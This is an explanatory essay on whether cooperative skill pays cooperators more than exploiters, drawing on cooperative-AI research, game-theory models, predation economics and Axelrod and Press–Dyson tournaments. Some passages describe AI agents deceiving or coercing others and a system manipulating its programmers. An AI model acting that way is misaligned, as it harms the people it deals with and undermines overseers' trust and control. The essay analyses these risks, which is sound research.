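# The positive-sum argument: does cooperative skill pay cooperators more than exploiters?

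## What is the positive-sum argument, and who makes it?

According to the positive-sum argument, cooperators gain more than exploiters do from the skills that help agents cooperate, such as understanding others, communicating with them and making commitments they can rely on. Swindlers and extortionists also benefit from these skills, but the argument is that they gain less, because cooperation creates value while exploitation only moves it, and because an exploiter can take no more than the victims have. The argument draws on ideas from game theory, economics and evolutionary biology, most of them decades old. The current discussion goes back to 2020, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors from the AI company DeepMind asked whether making machines better at cooperating would do more good than harm.

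### Creating value and moving it

Suppose a woman owns a bicycle that is worth 100 euros to her, and a neighbour would pay up to 160 for it. If she sells it for 130, each of them is 30 better off. Those 60 euros are a surplus, which is value that agents create by acting together, beyond what they would have had separately. If they had settled on 140, the surplus would still be 60, but 10 of it would have gone to the seller instead of the buyer. That 10 is a transfer, which moves value from one agent to another without creating any. Haggling over the price is zero-sum, since one side gains what the other loses, but the sale as a whole is positive-sum because the total grows. Game theorists call a setting like this mixed-motive because the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A thief who takes the bicycle only transfers value, and can gain no more than the bicycle. In these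 terms, a cooperator gains by creating surplus and sharing it, while an exploiter gains by taking what others hold.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) pointed out that pure conflict is rare among conceivable games. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority give the players some common interest. When there are three players, two of them typically have a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. However, this count doesn't show how often people or machines end up in each game. The authors believe that pure conflict is also relatively rare in the real world, but they do not measure it.

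The standard model of a mixed-motive setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice, and receive these payoffs (player A's comes first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. Mutual cooperation yields 6 in total, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player who defects on a cooperating partner gains 2 while the partner loses 3, so the total falls by 1. Yet the defector's 5 is the highest payoff in the table, so in a single round the exploiter does better than any cooperator, even though mutual cooperation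 produces the larger total. If cooperators are to earn more, the reason must lie outside the single round: in later rounds, in the choice of partners, or in some way for the players to bind themselves.

### Skills that serve both ends

Dafoe discussed the last of these possibilities in an interview that the careers charity 80,000 Hours released on 14 February 2025. He called the Prisoner's Dilemma the standard simple example of a commitment problem. Both players know they would be better off cooperating, but they cannot sign a treaty under which each cooperates only if the other does. Such a treaty would raise each player's payoff from 1 to 3.

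When A alone can make a binding commitment, A can announce that if B cooperates, a coin toss will decide whether A cooperates too, and that if B defects, A will certainly defect. B can then expect 1.5 from cooperating (an even chance of 3 or 0) and 1 from defecting, so B cooperates and A gets 4 on average. A takes most of the surplus, but B is still better off than with no deal. However, A gets this result by making a believable statement of what will happen to B otherwise, and an extortionist needs to be able to do the same.

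Understanding and communication can also serve both cooperation and exploitation. Dafoe and colleagues observe that an agent must know about another agent to strike a bargain with it, and that knowing a target's weaknesses is just as useful for coercion, by which they mean getting something through threats or force. Where interests partly conflict, honest agents and liars alike need to send messages that others take for honest and to tell honest messages from false ones. The targets can also be AI agents. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) treats deception and coercion as measurable capabilities of AI agents. Deception gives the target false information to act on, and coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing penalties. Even if an AI agent feels nothing, another agent can threaten the tasks it has to complete and the tools it depends on.

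Abilities of this kind are "dual-use", a term from Cold War export controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, adds punishment to the list. Agents can use punishment for extortion, but social norms also cannot function unless agents can punish a breach. *Back-fire Risks* concludes that essentially every capability that gives influence over others is dual-use.

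In the interview, Dafoe distinguished cooperative skill from a cooperative disposition. He said that a person who bargains through an AI system would not want it to be nice, but would want "a faithful delegate" that can find a deal with the other side's equally faithful delegate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, draws the same distinction between capabilities, what a system can do, and propensities, what it tends to do. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the two separately. Its benchmark uses paired prompts about civic disputes, some asking a language model for legitimate help, such as arguing one side's case, and others pressing it to leave out facts or invent a consensus. The benchmark counts refusals separately, since a model that declines everything has not shown that it can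 cooperate. A cooperator and an exploiter may thus have the same skill, and the positive-sum argument is about what each can gain by using it.

### The hypothesis of 2020

A research field that tries to improve cooperative skill has to ask whether it will help exploiters more than cooperators. Dafoe and colleagues propose the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" as a baseline for further study. The hypothesis is that if a wide range of agents become much better at cooperating, the usual result is a net gain in welfare that is also widely shared. They support it with two theoretical arguments and one historical argument.

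Cooperation, by definition, makes the cooperating agents better off. The authors treat this gain as a first-order effect and harm to outsiders, such as the buyers who face a price-fixing ring, as a second-order effect. They find it plausible that the direct gains will often outweigh the harm when many agents acquire cooperative skill. This is a presumption rather than a proof, because "first-order" and "second-order" describe which effect comes first, not which is larger. The authors concede that the presumption's strength depends on the social context and on the kind of skill that improves, and they call the question open.

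The authors argue that when both sides of a conflict get better at threats and deceit, their improvements tend to cancel, just as two chess players who train equally hard gain no advantage over each other. Improvements in cooperation add up, and may even reinforce each other, because cooperators benefit from skilled partners and so have a motive to teach them, while exploiters have no motive to train their victims. The authors think this point applies best to coercion that transfers wealth without destroying any. For destructive coercion they rely on deterrence, citing the restraint of nuclear powers towards each other, which is a single case with a short record. Cancelling also requires both sides to improve, and the argument faces a harder test where one side's gain is mostly another's loss.

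The argument from history is that larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. For example, single cells gave way to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and states. The same authors think that competition between groups plausibly drove those transitions. This makes the record harder to interpret, because groups that cooperated well internally may also have been good at beating other groups.

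They also warn that it may be hard to train an agent to cooperate without also training it to coerce, because punishment often sustains cooperation. A contract, for example, works because each party accepts a penalty for breach. They add that whether cooperative skill benefits cooperators more than exploiters may depend on how power and skill are distributed. And they wonder whether some abilities inherently favour cooperation. One candidate is cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff, since a listener who loses by them can stop listening. Another is commitment that several parties enter jointly, as in a legal contract, whereas the coin-tossing player above needed a commitment she could make alone.

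### Three claims that come apart

Three different claims are easily confused here. The net-benefit claim is that society as a whole gains when cooperative skill spreads. The cancelling claim is that adversaries' gains in coercive skill offset each other. The comparative claim is that an individual cooperator gains more than an individual exploiter from the same improvement in skill. This comparative claim is the positive-sum argument in its strict form. It sharpens the hypothesis that Dafoe and colleagues stated, which concerns total welfare.

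The net-benefit claim can be true when the comparative claim is false. Suppose a new skill lets each of 1,000 cooperators create 2 more units of value, and each of 10 swindlers take 50 more units from the cooperators. The cooperators create 2,000 and lose 500, so each is 1.5 better off, while each swindler is 50 better off. Society is 2,000 richer. The reverse can also happen. Two firms might each earn 10 from a joint plant whose smoke costs the town 30, while a fraudster with the same talent for negotiation makes 5. The cancelling claim doesn't settle either case, because it covers only adversaries who improve together, and not exploiters who improve when their victims do not.

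The net-benefit claim may be enough for a social planner. But an agent deciding how to use a talent looks at its own return, as does a company deciding what sort of agent to deploy. If exploiters gain more per head than cooperators, the number of swindlers will grow beyond ten.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe restated the hypothesis as a claim about net benefit. He called cooperative skill "a dual-use capability" that is beneficial in good hands and harmful in the hands of antisocial actors. He thought raising everyone's skill probably helps on balance, because there are "more collective wins to be unlocked than there are antisocial harms". He compared this to trade. Two parties who start trading with each other may drop previous partners, but global trade is beneficial on net because every partner looks for its best role in the world economy, and virtually everyone eventually gains.

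The comparison fits exclusion better than exploitation. A supplier who loses a customer can look for another, and that search spreads the gains, but a person who has lost her savings to fraud has no such remedy. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the case of farm animals, which cannot bargain and have suffered heavily from human cooperation. Dafoe accepted the example and warned that people could be left behind as trading partners if AI systems come to cooperate much better with one another than with humans.

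### Choosing which skills to build

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that Dafoe helped to found, chooses which cooperative skills to promote, which suggests that it doesn't consider every broad gain in cooperative skill reliably good. In *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a seminar held on 10 March 2022, Clifton and Martin (2022) argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that "robustly" improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". The foundation has adopted this as its policy and wants research to advance capabilities that raise welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to capabilities that can also be used to deceive, manipulate or disempower others.

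That is a stricter standard than the 2020 hypothesis, under which a skill passes if its benefits outweigh its harms once many agents have it. Few skills may meet the stricter standard. The foundation's examples of abilities that can be dangerous are understanding other agents and committing to agreements, two of the capabilities on which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* builds the field. In its funding call, the foundation invites work on how far such selective development is possible. In its course, it acknowledges that it is not yet clear what this would look like and advises researchers to err on the side of caution in the meantime. Dafoe is a trustee of the foundation, so its policy is best read as a precaution in case the hypothesis is wrong.

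Other researchers would withhold social skill from AI systems more generally. In the interview, Dafoe described two routes to advanced AI. Systems could become very good at cooperating while still unremarkable at physics, or superhuman at materials science while still amateurs at dealing with others. He favours the first route because rapid technical change will bring disruptions that people can only manage by cooperating. Some in the safety community favour the second because a socially simple system is easier to manage and will not outwit its users. Dafoe said that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had argued strongly for this in the past, but added that he could not speak for them.

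Yudkowsky's own writing contains the idea. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he described drafting principles, as part of a work of fiction, for an AI that carries out one bounded task without destroying the world. The list, which another writer reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, includes the rule "The Thing shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail." One reason is that a system that accurately simulates a hostile mind might come under that mind's influence. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives another reason in its entry *Behaviorist genie*, and this one bears more directly on exploitation. A system that doesn't model minds in detail would be less able to deceive and manipulate its programmers, but could still do important work with material objects and technology. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky lists a system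 "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" among the thresholds of lethal danger. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged caution about AI designs that rely on models of people.

This worry can be valid even if the net-benefit claim is true of ordinary populations. Yudkowsky has in mind one system far more capable than everyone it deals with. Its victims have no comparable skill to counter its own. The 2020 hypothesis also depends on gains being broadly distributed, and in this case they are not.

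But a ban on modelling people would also rule out much human oversight, because people who oversee an AI's reasoning teach it something about themselves in the process. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted in a comment on the Arbital entry that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it. Yudkowsky himself argues in *AGI Ruin* that abilities do not separate neatly, since an algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. If the same is true of social skill, the foundation will find it hard to advance the cooperative use ahead of the exploitative one.

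According to Dafoe, Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman hold a third position. They agree that AI systems must be able to cooperate with each other, but they expect this ability to come with general intelligence, without special investment. If they are right, developers have little control over whether AI systems acquire these skills, so the gains from each way of using them matter even more.

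## Why would the same skill pay a cooperator more than an exploiter?

Written out in steps, the case for the comparative claim has four premises:

1. The skills that help agents cooperate also help them exploit others.
2. When two cooperators become more skilled, they create more surplus, and each gets part of it.
3. An exploiter creates nothing, so whatever it gains, its victims lose.
4. An exploiter cannot take more from a victim than the victim's holdings, meaning everything the victim has that an exploiter could take, including past savings.

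Conclusion: the same improvement in skill pays a cooperator more than it pays an exploiter.

The conclusion can be false even if all four premises are true. The ten swindlers imagined earlier fit every premise, provided their victims had enough to take, yet each swindler gained 50 while each cooperator gained 1.5. The argument needs a further premise, about how much each side gains, which we can work out with a small model.

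### A model of random meetings

The model is a deliberately simple illustration and does not come from the literature. Agents in a large population meet in pairs at random. A fraction p of them cooperate and the rest exploit. When two cooperators meet, they create a surplus and each earns b. When an exploiter meets a cooperator, it takes t from her. Two exploiters get nothing from each other. Any agent's chance of meeting a cooperator is p, so the average incomes per meeting are:

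- cooperator: pb − (1 − p)t
- exploiter: pt

Now everyone acquires a new skill. It adds g to what each of two cooperators earns when they meet, and d to what an exploiter takes from a cooperator. Subtracting the old incomes from the new ones gives the gains:

- cooperator: pg − (1 − p)d
- exploiter: pd

Cooperators gain more when pg − (1 − p)d is greater than pd. Adding (1 − p)d to both sides leaves pg on the left and d on the right, because p and 1 − p sum to 1. The condition is therefore

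d < pg.

The missing premise, in words, is that the extra amount an exploiter gets from a victim is smaller than a cooperator's chance of meeting a partner multiplied by the extra amount she earns with one. The whole of d counts against the cooperators, although only some meetings end in theft, because bigger takings both lower cooperators' incomes and raise exploiters'.

The average gain across the population is p²g for any d, because exploiters gain exactly what cooperators lose to them. The net-benefit claim therefore always holds in this model.

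### Four cases

In all the following cases, g is 5, and only the share of cooperators and the skill's effect on exploiters vary.

| Case | p | d | pg | Cooperator gains | Exploiter gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takings stay fixed | 0.9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Exploiters take half of the new wealth, many cooperators | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| Exploiters take half of the new wealth, few cooperators | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
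| Exploiters take a larger share of old and new wealth | 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.95 | 4.95 |

The positive-sum argument is strongest when exploiters take a fixed amount. A pickpocket who takes the cash in a wallet gets no more when his victims become better at running a business together, provided they keep the proceeds elsewhere. Cooperators gain 5p and exploiters gain nothing, so cooperators gain more however few of them there are.

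If exploiters can take half of the new wealth, d is 2.5. When nine in ten agents are cooperators, a cooperator gains 4.5 from her partners and loses 0.25 to exploiters, which leaves 4.25. An exploiter gains 2.25 from the skill, about half as much.

When only three in every ten agents are cooperators, the same skill leaves cooperators worse off. They gain 1.5 from their few partners but lose 1.75 to the many exploiters, for a net loss of 0.25. Exploiters do better, gaining 0.75, though they gained more when cooperators were plentiful.

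This reversal depends on an assumption about savings. When p is 0.3, a cooperator earns the extra 5 in only three meetings out of ten, or 1.5 per meeting on average. An exploiter can take 2.5 from each victim only if victims have saved earnings from several meetings or have older wealth to lose. If exploiters can instead take only half of what a cooperator newly earns per meeting, d falls to 0.75, and cooperators gain 0.975 against 0.225 for exploiters. Under that limit, cooperators gain more at any value of p, since a fraction of pg is always less than pg. A shortage of cooperators therefore weakens the comparative claim when it reduces what cooperators earn together without equally reducing what an exploiter can take from a victim.

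Exploiters can gain more from the skill than cooperators even where most agents cooperate, if victims already hold enough wealth. Suppose nine agents in ten cooperate, each victim already holds 20, and the skill raises the share taken from 0.1 to 0.3. Before the skill, an exploiter took 2 from each victim. Afterwards it takes three tenths of 25 (the old 20 plus the new 5), which is 7.5. So d is 5.5, and 4 of that comes from the victims' old savings. Cooperators gain 3.95 and exploiters 4.95. Cooperators would have gained more than exploiters if the victims had started with less than 15, or if the share taken had risen to less than 0.26.

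The holdings limit makes very little difference here. An exploiter who previously took 2 could take at most 23 more before the victim had nothing left, but cooperators already gain less than exploiters once d passes 4.5. People accumulate savings over a lifetime, while a new skill adds to their earnings a little at a time. A pensioner with 200,000 euros in the bank may save 500 euros a year by becoming better at dealing with tradesmen. A fraudster whose skill has improved equally could take up to 200,000 euros from her, which is 400 times her yearly gain. The limit supports the comparative claim only where victims have little beyond what they have recently earned, or where most of their wealth is out of an exploiter's reach.

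### Earning more and gaining more

The condition d < pg compares gains from a skill, not total earnings, so exploiters can gain less from the skill and still earn more than cooperators. Suppose nine in ten agents cooperate, two cooperators who meet earn 3 each, and an exploiter who meets a cooperator takes 10 from them. Cooperators then average 1.7 per meeting and exploiters average 9. If the skill adds 5 to each partner's earnings and nothing to what exploiters take, the cooperators' average rises to 6.2 while the exploiters' stays at 9.

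A skill can also raise exploiters' earnings by more than cooperators' and still leave cooperation the better choice. If partners in the case with old savings of 20 earn 10 each before they learn the skill, cooperators go from 8.8 to 12.75 and exploiters from 1.8 to 6.75. Cooperators still earn nearly twice as much, so an agent choosing between the two occupations would still cooperate, though a second skill of the same kind might change that.

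The two comparisons therefore matter for different decisions. An agent choosing an occupation compares incomes, while someone deciding whether to spread a skill through a population wants to know the gains from it. A developer of AI systems who finds that d is below pg knows that the skill narrows the advantage of exploitation or widens that of cooperation, but still doesn't know which of the two pays better.

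### Usher's analysis of theft

In the model, theft moves value without destroying any, but the economist Dan Usher argued that it has a social cost. *Theft as a Paradigm for Departures from Efficiency* (Usher 1987) divides that cost into four parts: what the thief could have produced with the same labour, what the victim could have produced instead of guarding against theft, whatever the theft itself destroys, and deadweight loss. Deadweight loss is the value lost because people change their behaviour, as when a farmer plants less because thieves will take part of the harvest. Usher proposed theft as a pattern for every departure from economic efficiency, since the costs of other departures can be divided in the same way.

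The model already accounts for the thief's labour, because a cooperator who meets an exploiter has no partner for that round, but it omits the other losses from theft. Suppose the skill also makes each theft more destructive, so that the victim loses a further amount c that nobody receives. A cooperator's gain then falls to pg − (1 − p)(d + c), while the exploiter's gain is still pd, which makes the comparative claim harder to satisfy.

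Waste can also make the skill a net loss for society, which was impossible in the simple model. This happens when (1 − p)c is greater than pg. With g at 5, society loses once c passes 5 if half the population exploits, but c has to pass 45 if only one agent in ten does. A population with few exploiters can therefore benefit from the skill even when exploitation is quite destructive.

Later work suggests that the waste is large. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as interaction in which each party pays for inputs that work against the other's, such as weapons or lawyers. They conclude that its costs considerably exceed the usual estimates of deadweight loss. These costs also matter for the cancelling claim, which holds that adversaries who improve together keep the same relative position. Two litigants who both hire better lawyers may have the same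 chance of winning as before, but each pays more. Wittenberg (2022), in *Predatory equilibria*, modelled agents who divide their energies between producing and seizing what others produce. Many of the worst outcomes, including economic collapse in some cases, occurred when the players were fairly evenly matched and predation was very successful.

### Producers and parasites

*Destructive Creativity* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003) contains the published model closest to the random-meeting model. Entrepreneurs in it either produce goods or act as parasites, extorting money from producers as did the gangs that controlled 40,000 Russian businesses in 1994. A producer earns a profit margin on its output. Each parasite approaches one producer at a time and demands a share of that producer's output, which is larger where self-defence is expensive.

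The three economists do not ask who gains more from a skill that improves both production and extortion, but the answer follows from their formulas. In an example with 90 producers and 10 parasites, the skill adds g to a producer's profit and d to a parasite's demand. Every parasite finds a victim and gains d. One producer in nine has to pay, so producers gain g − d/9 on average. Producers therefore gain more than parasites when d < 0.9g. Since 0.9 is the share of producers, p, this is again the condition d < pg, which applies whenever producers are at least half of the population.

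The two models give different results when parasites are in the majority. Several parasites may then approach the same producer, and only the first to arrive collects. With three producers for every seven parasites, a g of 5 and a d of 2.5, every producer pays once and still gains 2.5. Only three in seven parasites collect, so parasites gain about 1.07 on average. In random meetings, the same numbers left cooperators with a loss because a cooperator needed another cooperator to earn anything. A producer in *Destructive Creativity* makes goods alone and pays protection money only once per period.

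The economists' fuller version of the model, in *Predator or prey?* (2003), restores some of that mutual dependence. Each modern firm's profits become demand for the other firms' goods, so a producer earns more when there are more producers. Parasites need no fixed investment, and the paper sets their chance of punishment at zero. Under those assumptions, a shortage of producers hurts the remaining ones by weakening demand and raising their risk of extortion. Their position is closer to that of cooperators who can't find partners.

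A model with a single predator gives a different result. Coram's *An asymmetric dynamic struggle between pirates and producers* follows one pirate and one producer over time and finds that the pirate's best strategy is to farm the producer. As the producer's capacity grows, the pirate raids less and has fewer resources. In the random-meeting model's terms, a larger g would then come with less exploitation, which is even better for the cooperator than fixed takings. But Coram's pirate has one regular victim, and a thief who meets a stranger and moves on has no reason to leave anything for next time.

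These models don't establish how large d and pg are in real economies. The most direct challenge on that point comes from Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), who argue in *The Allocation of Talent* that in most countries talent earns more in rent seeking, the pursuit of existing wealth, than in starting firms. They reason that the most able people look for work where they can apply their ability on a large scale, which redistribution can offer as easily as production. If they are right, the comparative claim is false for the most talented people in most countries. Their evidence is that countries with a higher proportion of engineering students grow faster, while those with more law students grow more slowly. This supports their claim only indirectly, because growth rates do not measure what an individual lawyer or engineer gains from being more able, and lawyers also write the contracts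 that cooperators rely on.

### What the model leaves out

Cooperators in the model have to take whichever partner they meet, but real ones can often choose. Suppose, in the case where victims hold 20 and exploiters gain more, that cooperators manage to avoid half of their encounters with exploiters and meet each other instead. A cooperator's chance of a good partner rises from 0.9 to 0.95, while an exploiter's chance of finding a victim falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Cooperators now gain more from the skill, about 4.5 compared with about 2.5 for exploiters. Even a modest ability to recognise exploiters can therefore make a large difference where exploiters are rare, because the avoided meetings are spread over few exploiters and many cooperators, so each exploiter loses much more than each cooperator gains. However, the same skill may also make exploiters better at passing for cooperators.

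Defence is missing as well. In Grossman and Kim's model, from *Inequality, Predation and Welfare* (1996), producers can spend time and effort guarding what they make, and people turn to predation only if it lets them consume more. If everyone is equally productive and producers guard enough to deter all theft, the formulas imply that guarding takes a share of each producer's consumption that rises in proportion to how effective thieves would be. Suppose a new skill doubles that effectiveness and the share goes from a tenth to a fifth. Output must then rise by an eighth to keep producers where they were. If it rises by less, cooperators lose from the skill, even though nobody steals and no exploiter gains from it. When some people are much less productive than others, the rich may lose less by putting up with some theft than by deterring it all.

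*Producers and Predators* (1998), a later paper by Grossman, finds that the social cost of predation depends fundamentally on whether producers decide on guarding individually or collectively. *Predation, Protection, and Productivity* combines a model of firms that employ guards with World Bank survey data from 144 countries, and estimates that the effort put into protection substantially reduces output. Neither d nor pg includes this loss.

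Who gains more also depends on how the skill spreads. In the model, everyone learns it at once, but skills usually spread gradually. If a partnership yields extra only when both partners have the skill, the first cooperator to learn it has nobody to use it with, but an exploiter who learns a better way of reaching old savings can use it on the next victim. Exploiters may therefore gain more at first, even where d is below pg and cooperators will gain more in the end.

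Finally, the model keeps p fixed, although people can change sides. In Usher's 1987 model, as Grossman and Kim describe it, people choose whether to produce or prey based on what others are doing. Mehlum and colleagues use Usher's work to show that when parasites already crowd one another, more effective extortion attracts so many newcomers that both producers and parasites end up poorer. Changing numbers can also keep a society from becoming stable. *The Dynastic Cycle and the Stationary State* (Usher 1989) describes a society of farmers, bandits and rulers that may alternate between despotism and anarchy as the population grows and rulers with too little left to tax become bandits.

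## What limits how much an exploiter can gain?

The random-meeting model kept the share of cooperators fixed, but exploiters can reduce it. Their victims may go bankrupt, die out, move away or copy someone who does better, and each loss leaves the exploiters with less to take. This is the best support for the comparative claim, because it suggests that even a very skilled exploiter cannot prosper for long. How much it limits exploiters in a given case depends on whether victims can run out, whether they can leave, and whether they recover.

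### Axelrod's second tournament

The best-known example is a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The programs could react to earlier moves. Each move had an announced 0.00346 chance of being the last, so no program could be written to defect only on the final move. Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries and added a program that moved at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself.

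The entrants had all read an analysis of an earlier, smaller tournament, which a rule named TIT FOR TAT had won. The rule cooperates on the first move and then repeats its opponent's last move. Anatol Rapoport submitted it again, and it won again, averaging 434.73 points per game. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 453.

Axelrod called a tournament rule "nice" if it was never the first to defect. Nice rules took fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen. Some entrants had set out to exploit the forgiving opponents they expected to meet. One such rule, TESTER, defected on the first move, responded to any retaliation by cooperating, and otherwise ended up defecting every other move. It gained a lot against rules that were slow to retaliate, but came only forty-sixth because other rules punished its defections.

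The exception near the top was Paul Harrington's rule, which finished eighth with 425.46 points. It was a variant of TIT FOR TAT that also tested whether opponents would punish defection. It defected on move 37, whatever had happened before, and then defected at random more and more often. If an opponent retaliated immediately after one of these defections, it stopped defecting at random.

To simulate many rounds, Axelrod treated scores as numbers of offspring. A rule that scored twice as much as another had twice as many copies in the next generation. He then recalculated the averages for the new mix, without letting new rules enter. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the rules had almost disappeared. For about 200 generations, Harrington's rule spread along with TIT FOR TAT and the other successful nice rules. But the rules it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth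 generation it was extinct too. TIT FOR TAT was then the most successful rule and was still growing faster than any other.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that a naive rule always cooperates, and that an exploiter defects against it every other move. The exploiter then averages 4 and the naive rule 1.5. A reciprocator resists exploitation, so it and the exploiter get 2 each, as do two exploiters who meet. All other pairs cooperate and get 3. If the three types have shares x (naive), r (reciprocators) and e (exploiters), the average scores are:

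- exploiter: 4x + 2r + 2e
- reciprocator: 3x + 3r + 2e

The difference is x − r, so exploiters do better than reciprocators only while naive rules outnumber reciprocators. This cannot last, because naive rules get less from exploiters than reciprocators do and the same from everyone else. As long as there are exploiters, naive rules therefore become less common relative to reciprocators. Once reciprocators outnumber naive rules, exploiters decline as well.

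This result depends on the reciprocators. Without them, exploiters would always outscore naive rules until only exploiters remained, earning 2 each. Exploiters do badly once they run out of victims, with or without reciprocators, but cooperation survives only if some cooperators are hard to exploit.

### When victims come back

In Axelrod's rerun, an exploiter could run out of victims permanently, because a rule that had disappeared never returned. In a single tournament, though, the weak rules are always there. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving code 25,000 times. TIT FOR TAT won about 63 per cent of the runs, and Harrington's rule came fifth on average. The researchers then held a much larger tournament with 272 strategies. Computer-trained strategies took most of the top places. They cooperated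 with one another and appeared to exploit weaker strategies. The best original entry, which was not TIT FOR TAT, came sixteenth.

Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate solutions, to find strategies that did well against eight representative rules from the tournament. In 11 of 40 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than TIT FOR TAT. These strategies defected on the first move, used the opponent's response to identify the one rule they could exploit, and settled into cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod pointed out that they would destroy the basis of their own success if the exploited rule could become rarer, but in these runs the eight rules were fixed.

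Victims can also reappear by chance. When nobody defects, reciprocators and naive cooperators behave identically and get the same payoff, so naive cooperators can spread until defectors find them. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations that copy successful strategies and sometimes try random ones. Populations of 100 often remained at low payoffs. Populations of 1,000 in which one player in a hundred tried a random strategy each generation reached full cooperation wherever it gave the highest payoff, even when helpers gave up 95 per cent of what the other player gained. Nowak explains that a large population can keep a variety of strategies, which slows the drift towards leniency. The supply of easy victims therefore depends partly on how many cooperators remain ready to retaliate when nobody is defecting.

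### Extortion

Harrington's rule gave up when an opponent retaliated. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found a kind of exploitation that makes giving in the victim's best reply. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in a long repeated game can fix how the two divide any surplus over mutual defection, whatever the other does. Since mutual defection pays 1, an extortioner who demands three times her partner's surplus enforces

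her score − 1 = 3 × (his score − 1).

The exploiter needs to remember only the last round. One strategy that works is to cooperate with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only she cooperated, 7/26 if only her opponent cooperated, and 0 if both defected.

If he gives in and always cooperates, the fraction c of rounds in which she cooperates must satisfy c = 11c/13 + 7(1 − c)/26, so c = 7/11. In seven of every eleven rounds, both get 3, and in the other four she gets 5 and he gets nothing. She averages about 3.73 and he averages about 1.91. Her surplus over the 1 each would get from mutual defection is therefore 2.73, three times his 0.91. He would do worse by always defecting, because she would soon stop cooperating for good and both would get 1.

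An extortioner does poorly against another extortioner. Each enforces a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Sooner or later they defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again. Each then earns 1 per round, while two ordinary cooperators would each earn 3.

If everyone else always cooperates, extortioners can coexist stably with them. With the numbers above, the two types earn the same when five ninths of the population are cooperators. Both then average about 2.52, less than the 3 that everyone would earn without extortion. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found a stable mixture of this kind but also showed that other strategies can invade it. A player who always defects would average about 3.22 there, earning 5 against each cooperator and losing nothing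 to the extortioners, so defectors would multiply and the cooperators would die out.

When Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations that could adopt any strategy with a memory of one round, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten players with their settings. In a group that small, a player can get ahead by scoring more than the few others, even if everyone's score is low. In larger groups, extortioners helped break up populations of pure defectors but then gave way to more cooperative strategies.

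Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified a class of "generous" strategies that often replace extortionate ones. Like an extortioner, a generous player ties her score to her partner's, but hers falls further below the full-cooperation payoff when cooperation is incomplete. She never outscores her partner, yet generous players do very well with each other. In simulated populations of 100 that began with extortioners, generous strategies took over.

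An extortioner could avoid her losses against other extortioners by recognising them and cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

But extortioners don't need to recognise each other if they never meet. Hilbe and colleagues also modelled two separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. When the microbes adapted faster than the hosts, the hosts came to extort them and in one simulation kept more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Each microbe did best by giving in, and the hosts adapted too slowly to switch to simple defection, which would have gained them more for a while. In this case the microbes neither ran out nor left, and the extortion lasted.

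### Extortioners against people

People can refuse a bad deal even when refusing costs them money. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against either an extortionate or a generous computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. The extortioners outscored their human partners, as the theory predicts, but earned only 19 to 21 cents per round, while the generous programs earned nearly 24. People cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with extortioners and 68 per cent with generous programs. A player who cooperated 10 percentage points less with the harsher extortioner earned about 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents.

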